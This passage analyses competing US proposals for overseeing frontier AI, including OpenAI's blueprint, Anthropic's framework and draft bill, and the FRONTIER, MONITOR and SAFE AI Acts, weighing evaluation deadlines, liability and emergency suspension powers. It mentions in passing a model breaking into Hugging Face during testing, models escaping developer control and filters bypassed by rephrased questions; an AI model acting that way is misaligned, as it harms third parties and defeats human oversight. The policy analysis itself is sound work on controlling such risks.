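### What happens when CAISI misses the deadline

As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each release three covered models a year and CAISI can finish ten of the fifteen evaluations in time. The deadline rule would let the other five models go on sale without a completed evaluation. If developers doubled their releases and CAISI's capacity stayed the same, the share of models sold without a completed evaluation would rise from one third to two thirds.

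Khan objects that the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The following calculation assumes a six-month extension. For simplicity, it also assumes that models arrive evenly through the year, that CAISI evaluates them in the order they arrive, and that the original deadline is short enough to ignore.

| Rule and capacity | First-year models released unevaluated | Second-year models released unevaluated | Longest extra wait |
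|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic permission, ten evaluations a year | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 | None |
| Six-month extension, ten evaluations a year | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | Six months |
| Six-month extension, rising to twenty evaluations in the second year | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | About four months |

The extension works well for the first year's models, because CAISI finishes the five left over early in the second year. But those evaluations take time that the second year's models need. If capacity stays at ten, the queue grows until waits reach six months, and five of each year's models are then released unevaluated after a long delay. An extension therefore gives Congress time to expand CAISI but doesn't remove the need to. It is more useful if the shortage is temporary, for instance because several companies release models in the same month.

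If CAISI could test the ten most worrying models first, the five it missed would probably be the least dangerous, but OpenAI does not say whether CAISI could choose the order. It also does not rule out finishing an evaluation late. A late evaluation would still be useful unless the developer had published the model's weights, because the developer could add safeguards or withdraw the model.

American law has tried both defaults. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency took no action. In 2016, Congress required the agency to decide on each chemical before a company could make it. Reviews have often run far past 90 days since then, the outcome OpenAI fears. Merger law is closer to Khan's suggestion. Large companies must usually wait 30 days before they merge,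 and the government can extend the wait by demanding more information, but it must go to court to stop the deal. An evaluator could likewise have the power to extend a review without becoming a licensing office.

### The resilience plan

In the last part of the blueprint, which covers the rest of government, OpenAI asks for tighter export controls on advanced chips, investment in computing and energy, and AI tools for cyber and biological defence. It also wants legal certainty for developers who share safety information with each other. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law, and warns that the precedents are narrow. Existing protections for sharing information about cyber threats mostly cover technical facts about attacks, whereas conversations about evaluation methods and lessons for release could help competitors coordinate their business.

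One item in OpenAI's blueprint could strengthen the evaluation by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A developer who released a model after a missed deadline could sell it to the public but perhaps not to the government, which would give the developer some reason to help CAISI finish. The effect depends on which evaluations are recognized. If private ones also counted, the developer could get one elsewhere and still sell to the government.

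Khan considers this one of the more enforceable proposals, since the government controls its own purchases and needs no new authority. By contrast, OpenAI gives no measure for its aim that defensive capabilities should grow faster than offensive ones, so nobody could tell whether the government had achieved it.

### Missing definitions and measurements

Khan's main complaint is that OpenAI presents its proposals as a list of duties, when they have to be built in sequence and nobody has started much of that work. OpenAI anticipates part of this complaint by describing its recommendations as guiding principles and saying that new responsibilities should arrive gradually, together with the staff, money and authority to carry them out. This answers some of Khan's objections much better than others.

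The missing definitions look fixable through ordinary legislative work. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the idea. An employee who reported a danger could not be sure that the law protected the report. Khan's warning about "critical safety incident" comes from experience. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. But Congress could start from California's law, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Congress might choose different numbers.

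The capability threshold also needs a definition, and phasing in the duties does not help with that. As with a licence, the cost could deter a challenger near the threshold, so Khan thinks OpenAI's promise to protect startups depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

Measurement is a harder problem because researchers have no agreed test for loss of control or for progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI concedes that measures of recursive self-improvement are lacking and asks CAISI to develop them with companies, academics and other agencies. Phasing in the duties makes sense, because a company should not face penalties under a test that does not exist. But Khan worries about who would write the test, since developers would supply many of the measurements and much of the expertise, and whoever defines the benchmark largely defines what counts as dangerous. Khan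 proposes taking industry's advice but publishing the methods, having others validate them, and leaving the final text to CAISI.

The transparency reports have a similar weakness. The developer would write its own framework, report on it and choose what to redact, while the annual auditor would check compliance with the framework but not whether the report was complete. Khan proposes that companies also file an unredacted copy with a regulator. This seems an easy improvement, and OpenAI's reasons for allowing redactions in public reports do not apply to the regulator's copy.

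### A broad mandate and vague liability

CAISI would have to evaluate models, set standards, certify assessors, coordinate with agencies and foreign governments, and devise ways to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan doubts that a new institution could develop so many immature fields at once, since they all need the same scarce experts. OpenAI's answer is again to introduce the system gradually, with CAISI building expertise, capacity and credibility before evaluations become compulsory.

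That is a sensible order, but OpenAI does not say who would decide that CAISI was ready. It also gives no dates, though it wants work on recursive self-improvement to begin urgently. A Congress that disliked the evaluation requirement could postpone it indefinitely by keeping CAISI's budget small. An optimistic official could declare CAISI ready too early, leading to the missed deadlines in the illustration. To address both risks, a statute could start the requirement once CAISI passed a published readiness test, such as completing 90% of its voluntary evaluations on time over a year. It could also require an explanation to Congress if CAISI had not passed after two years.

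Phasing also matters for preemption. Khan fears that Congress could preempt state laws before the federal tests work. OpenAI proposes preempting them only once the comprehensive federal framework is "in place", but that could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that the agency is able to do its job.

On liability, Khan's criticism holds in full. OpenAI says that companies should remain accountable for severe harms, without "blanket safe harbors". A court would need to know much more:

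- whether a victim must prove that the developer was careless, or only that its model caused the harm;
- who may sue;
- whether a company that followed CAISI's advice has a complete defence, or merely good evidence that it took care.

These choices matter more here than in a licensing system because CAISI cannot stop a release, so the design relies partly on developers' fear of later consequences. If following CAISI's advice reduced a company's liability and ignoring it increased the risk of losing a lawsuit, developers would have a financial reason to follow it. But even under a well-drafted rule, a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe, and the damages from a very large one could exceed what any company can pay. Khan therefore considers the design workable for most risks and weakest for the extreme ones that OpenAI wrote it to address.

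### Whether OpenAI has changed its position

In September 2026, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated development required more than voluntary commitments, and asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal. That fits the company's longer history, since OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that month, including some it had earlier declined to support. But its June proposal would already have made evaluations and audits compulsory, so neither Lehane's request nor OpenAI's support for independent audits under the FRONTIER Act, which CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, was a reversal of its position in June.

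OpenAI did change its position on incidents. The June proposal covered only incidents involving deployed models, so it would probably have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. In September, Lehane wanted companies to notify affected organisations promptly when a model got past their security during development or evaluation and gained material access to protected systems or data.

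Altman then said that older safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, and that attention now had to shift to developing and testing them safely. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an explicit argument for why the work is safe, before certain training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially. By this reasoning, the evaluation that OpenAI proposed in June comes too late for some dangers. Altman also said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act.

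That month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Lehane asked governments to agree on safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. In June, OpenAI had wanted CAISI to inform decisions about the pace of AI but had proposed no such thresholds.

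A November essay by Lehane may go further still. Jolyen (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*, summarises it as calling for enforceable standards, public oversight and mechanisms to restrict or shut down potentially dangerous systems. Those mechanisms could be government powers or only controls that companies build into their own products, so the phrase is weak evidence that OpenAI now accepts blocking authority.

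On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could be relaxed as safeguards and human abilities improve. They argued that even a system designed to follow human intentions could escape control if nobody understood it. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

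OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

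This partly provides the measurements that Khan found missing. With enough access to a model, CAISI could calculate perplexity itself on text that it kept secret, instead of trusting the developer's figure. But a fair comparison requires using the same text and adjusting for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Later training can also make a model much better at practical tasks without improving its perplexity, and perplexity does not measure whether a model would deceive its operators. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

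The November proposal is stricter than the June one about when development should stop, but less clear about who decides. Altman and Brockman address other developers and do not mention CAISI, Congress or any power to block a model. In a post the same day, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Lehane had said in September that industry standards should complement federal law, not replace it, so the essay does not necessarily mean that OpenAI has abandoned its premise. But if developers must demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, somebody has to judge whether they have done so, and a public body that could reject a demonstration would have the blocking authority that OpenAI's June proposal denied CAISI.

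## The case for private evaluators backed by government power to intervene

Anthropic and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would give the government the power to intervene, which OpenAI's June proposal withheld, but only on grounds Congress sets in law in advance. Private organisations would do most of the assessment. A public agency would read their reports and intervene if a company failed in a specified way or a model became dangerous enough.

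A private evaluator can pay market salaries to specialists whom a federal agency would struggle to hire, but it cannot force a company to do anything. The government can, but critics such as Dean Ball fear that it would use a broad licensing power badly. If the government could intervene only on narrow grounds, officials would have to identify a particular failure or danger before acting, and companies would know in advance what could lead to intervention.

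Anthropic once put more weight on disclosure, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because capabilities are rising so quickly. It cites Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers above thresholds for compute (10²⁵ operations) and for either revenue or research spending. Testing would cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could amplify the other three.

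Every six months, each developer would publish a risk report on the models it sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report would explain what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards apply and how much risk remains. Anthropic wants outsiders to be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion as they would with full access.

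An independent evaluator would then check the report. It would see the unredacted version, use the developer's most capable models, and question the company. Its published review would cover the quality of the analysis, the redactions, and any disagreement about the level of risk. The developer could protect confidential information but could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator published.

In Anthropic's main option for enforcement, an agency could act on four violations:

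1. The developer has not completed and published a required risk report, outside evaluation or system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model).
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

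An agency with few technical staff could establish the first three largely from documents and interviews. The fourth requires a difficult technical judgment, but the developer or the evaluator has already made it.

The agency could seek a fine, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Fines for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

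Anthropic suggests several ways Congress could restrain the agency. Congress could require it to sue for every remedy, with either a fast track for imminent dangers or a temporary order that ends unless a court upholds it. Congress could also require equal treatment of equally capable models and let developers appeal quickly to the courts.

The most consequential option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Suppose officials concluded from classified intelligence that a model was helping a foreign group develop a pathogen, but a competent evaluator with full access had found no significant risk. The agency could not act under this law because none of the four violations would have occurred. Congress might accept that limit to prevent politically motivated interventions, but private evaluators would then make the most important judgment in the system.

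### Anthropic's draft bill

After Politico obtained a copy of a draft bill, Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating the bill in Congress (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The draft keeps the June framework's outside evaluations and public reports but gives the government much less room to act.

The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours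 to report it to the department.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The objection has a solid basis. In June the Commerce Department halted two Anthropic models under export controls, whereas the draft would require a judge's order and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but officials would first have to gather enough evidence to satisfy a judge.

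### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Its sponsors turned the sections on frontier oversight into a separate bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican sponsors (Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin) and three Democrats (Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam). They introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees.

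The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use |
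| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

A developer must meet both the spending and sales tests to reach a higher tier, while meeting either one is enough under Anthropic's framework. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, which requires no audit or outside assessment.

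The compute threshold is ten times Anthropic's, and officials could raise it but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Officials should be able to lower it, because more efficient training could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The verification organization reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which gives it a good reason to report bad news.

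A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organizations, set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, receive incident reports and order extra assessments. The bill creates the post in one line of its definitions and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it. The bill provides no money for the work apart from fees to cover the cost of registration.

Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, about 0.7% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. Anthropic proposes fines based on revenue, which might deter the largest companies more, but does not propose a percentage.

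The Secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would also cover modified versions and, unless it stated otherwise, later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

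The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in property damage. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe itself might be a year away. A developer would argue for the narrower, everyday meaning, and judges would decide without deferring to the department. Congress should clarify which meaning applies before passing the bill, because the two readings give the Secretary very different powers.

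These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill does not clearly stop officials from using export controls for another stated reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government. It therefore might not have prevented the June intervention against Anthropic.

### What Trahan's revision changed

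Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They list three changes:

- Federal law would displace only less stringent state laws.
- Developers would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- Developers would face disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

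The change to incident reporting addresses an uncertainty in the July bill, which requires reports on "loss of control" but does not define it. A developer could dispute whether the term covers a model that breaks into another company during a test. Anthropic's framework is narrower, covering loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and allows 15 days for a report.

Outside Congress, OpenAI backed the July version's independent audits, and the consumer group Public Knowledge called that version the best proposal so far (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*). Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it displaced state safeguards and lacked a channel for whistleblowers (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). These groups were judging the July text, so their positions do not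 show who supports the revision.

Losing Obernolte could matter even though Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They will have 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The July bill will expire with the present Congress, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier safety bills from both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

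### One model under both procedures

Suppose a company large enough to face the strictest duties in both systems releases a model in January, after its own tests show adequate safeguards. Neither system requires outside approval before release. In April, the company's evaluator discovers that a few rephrased questions get past the filters and produce useful help with growing a dangerous virus.

The table follows Anthropic's June framework and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. It assumes that Congress chose Anthropic's option of making the agency go to court.

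| Stage | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reports | The evaluator publishes its review | Day 0: the verification organization sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company |
| The company responds | No set procedure | Within 14 days: the company describes its planned fixes |
| Someone judges the response | The agency decides whether one of the four violations has occurred | Within 7 more days: the verification organization gives a signed opinion on the fixes |
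| The public learns of it | From the evaluator's review | Within 30 days of the report: the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
| The fixes are inadequate, but the danger is not imminent | The agency can sue for a fine, a ban on further models or, in extreme cases, limits on this one | The Under Secretary can order another assessment; the Attorney General can sue if the company broke a rule or its own framework |
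| The danger is imminent | The agency asks for a fast-track ruling or, if Congress allows it, imposes a temporary order | The verification organization tells the Secretary within 72 hours; the Secretary can suspend the model |

In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act is likely to work faster. The Secretary can act without a warning from the verification organization, and does not have to act on one. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and the Secretary can skip the usual notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing within the department, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.

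The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model suspended after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. The company cannot challenge the suspension in court until the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. It could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the suspension. This power is substantial, but much more limited than an export control with no deadline or required finding.

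Anthropic's June framework is stronger than the FRONTIER Act against a serious danger that is not imminent. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk is itself a violation, so the agency can seek a remedy at once. Under the Act, a company could submit weak fixes on time, send the Under Secretary the verification organization's opinion that they were inadequate, and perhaps keep selling the model. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might close the gap. If they don't, the Attorney General would need to show that the company had broken its own framework, which would be easier if that framework contained precise promises.

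Anthropic's October draft would not let the government block the model in the slower case, and would require a judge's order to block it in the imminent one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

### Models used only inside a company

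Neither system fully covers a model that a company keeps for its own use. Anthropic's risk reports would cover such a model if it were substantially riskier than the ones on sale, but the company itself would first judge whether it was. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", which may include models used only inside the company, since Anthropic elsewhere writes of deploying models internally. But a company facing a ban would have reason to argue that it doesn't.

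The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders and covers internal use separately. Large developers must normally send the Under Secretary a summary of internal risks every three months. Verification organizations must assess those risks, and the Secretary can stop internal use in an emergency.

The government could still learn of a new capability too late, because a developer need not publish a report on a model until it offers the model to outsiders. The verification organization must warn the government within seven days of concluding that a new capability has invalidated its earlier assessment, but it has to request records from the developer, and it cannot request them for a model it doesn't know exists. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to notify their verification organization before they begin using a more capable model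 internally.

Employees would often be the first to know about a critical safety incident. The July bill would let anyone report one confidentially, but unlike Anthropic's framework, it would not protect employees from retaliation. The new audits in Trahan's revision should also help with models that a company uses to build its next models, if auditors can examine that work while it is under way.

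### Rules that suit the firms proposing them

Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power over AI companies. Yeni Şafak reports that the administration excluded it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic's October draft would protect it from a repeat. The company circulated the draft privately, so the public learned only through a leak what it wanted from Congress.

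A company can still be right about a rule that benefits it. Every developer, and every customer who depends on a model, has reason to want protection from arbitrary suspensions. A fairer test is whether the proposal would also constrain the company that wrote it when that went against the company's interests. The June framework passes, because an unfavourable review by Anthropic's own evaluator could lead to a ban on its next model. The October draft does much worse, because it keeps the protection from government but drops most of the grounds for intervention.

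This objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which also limits other federal interventions but lets the Secretary act without a judge's permission. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to give developers clear rules while protecting the public from catastrophic risk. Companies would benefit from clear rules, but they would also face emergency orders, daily fines and published assessments.

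### The missing safety standard

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal standard for how safe a model must be, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford found the same gap in Trahan's revision. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but the topics listed in the bill are mostly procedural. For example, a company must explain in its framework how it chooses its risk thresholds, but the bill does not set those thresholds.

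Verification organizations would use a general test under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This test could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes if the test simply compares averages. Many people would reject a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster, especially if they bore the risk while others received most of the benefits.

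Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good numerical standards for loss of control, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The bill requires verification organizations to keep their methods current, and they lose their licences if those methods become obsolete. The supporters' reply is a good argument against putting detailed technical rules in a statute, but it does not justify letting a company leave a serious weakness unfixed after its own verification organization has identified it.

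Congress could improve the bill by adding the fourth violation Anthropic proposes, which would not require writing a technical standard. If a verification organization found a significant risk of catastrophe and judged the company's fixes inadequate, the government could go to court even if the danger was not imminent. The company could contest the finding, and a disagreement about a minor safeguard would not be enough to stop a model.

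### Too few evaluators

Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The company would still start with at least one qualified evaluator per developer within six months of the law's enactment, and would use public or pooled funding to help new organisations develop. Government evaluators might later supplement or replace the private ones.

The FRONTIER Act would begin more slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Assessments would become compulsory for very large developers one year after the first licensed organization had room for a client. Even if an organization had room as soon as the rules were ready, assessments might not become compulsory until about 18 months after enactment. If no applicant qualified for a license, they would never become compulsory. Annual audits would start after one year and would not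 depend on licensing.

Few companies would reach the highest tier, which makes the shortage more manageable. If six did, they would need at least 12 assessment reports a year. But each assessment requires expertise in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning, and the organization doing it must be independent of the industry that employs many of those experts. The bill would let the organization hire specialist subcontractors, though it would remain responsible for the result.

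Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter most for judging whether a model could help someone build or use weapons, because the relevant evidence may be secret. Congress could assign the weapons tests to government laboratories and leave the rest to private evaluators, who could examine a company's monitoring, security and decisions without classified information.

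More staff may not solve the technical problem of understanding the models. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. An honest evaluator may therefore have to report that it cannot tell whether a model is safe. Neither system clearly provides for that result. The FRONTIER Act requires the verification organization to disclose the limits of its assessment, and the third violation in Anthropic's system covers only a lack of time or access. An evaluator with enough of both might still reach no conclusion, and the company could keep selling the model in the meantime.

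## The case for government approval before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could sell a model until someone found a danger in it. Supporters of approval would instead keep the model off the market until a public authority was satisfied that it met a standard written by the government. They argue that penalties after a catastrophe come too late to protect the victims or deter the harm.

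In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of lawsuits makes a company careful enough and when the government needs to regulate in advance. Lawsuits work better if the company understands the risk better than officials do. They work badly if the harm would exceed what the company can pay, or if victims would probably never sue. All of these conditions are plausible for frontier AI, but inability to pay matters more as the possible disaster gets larger.

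Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Suppose a developer of that size plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $13 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for the public but not for the shareholders. A larger fine wouldn't change the shareholders' incentive, because they would already lose their entire investment.

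American drug law moved to prior approval in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people, and the government could seize it only because the label was wrong. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling after a fixed period if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, while the drug caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress then barred companies from selling any new drug until the FDA approved it.

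A government that can act only after release also misses dangers that arise earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful systems slowed or shut down. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, which would probably exclude the break-in at Hugging Face. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied groups therefore asked that models be examined more before companies deploy them internally, as well as before they sell them.

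Government approval had supporters before the 2026 incidents. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. Two years later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced systems out of commerce until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

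### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and companies would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime.

Schiff had argued in October that the AI industry has too strong a profit motive to police itself and faces a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that puts safety first risks falling behind one that doesn't. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) also compares AI with social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

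Because private organizations would do the assessments, the MONITOR Act could work much like the FRONTIER Act in daily practice, but an adverse report would have a different legal effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could keep selling the model unless the danger was imminent, while under the MONITOR Act the regulator could withhold approval. The company would have to persuade officials that the model was safe enough, whereas an emergency order requires officials to show that it is dangerous.

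A compulsory review does not always shift the burden this way. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November with a Republican co-sponsor, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. But MeriTalk reports that the company could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Khan found the same weakness in OpenAI's blueprint.

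### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would have the government do the testing itself. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In the outline's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs says that companies write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems.

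As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties.

Evaluators inside a company could learn what an outside tester would miss, such as which results worried the staff or whether engineers had switched off a monitoring system to meet a deadline. They would also know about a new model before the company announced it, which would close the FRONTIER Act's gap on internal models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make such access produce useful results. Access alone is not enough, because evaluators also need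 the right to run experiments and the time to finish them. After two years of working alongside the staff, an evaluator may also find it harder to write a damning report about colleagues.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In an ordinary negligence case, an organization whose systems a model had entered would have to prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers. If the developer were liable for the model's action itself, the victim would not have to prove carelessness.

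Congress would have to decide whether government approval protects a company from such lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device blocked most state lawsuits over its safety, but a year later it held that approval of a drug's label did not block a lawsuit over inadequate warnings. The rulings differed largely because the statutes were worded differently. If approval of an AI model blocked lawsuits, victims could be worse off than they are now whenever the regulator made a mistake.

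### Control over the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on recursive self-improvement. CAISI could require companies to specify and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

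Inputs are easier to check than capabilities, since an inspector can count chips and read electricity meters. But a limit on inputs would constrain capabilities less as recursive self-improvement sped up. If CAISI let a company double its training compute each year, and better methods made each operation three times as productive, the company would have the equivalent of six times as much compute after a year. If automated research raised that yearly productivity gain from three times to ten, the company would have the equivalent of twenty times as much compute while still obeying the limit.

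A limit on capabilities avoids this problem but depends on measurements that hardly exist. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a modest bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, could provide some of these measurements. It would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models. If companies propose their own limits, CAISI would also need the power to reject those that are too lenient.

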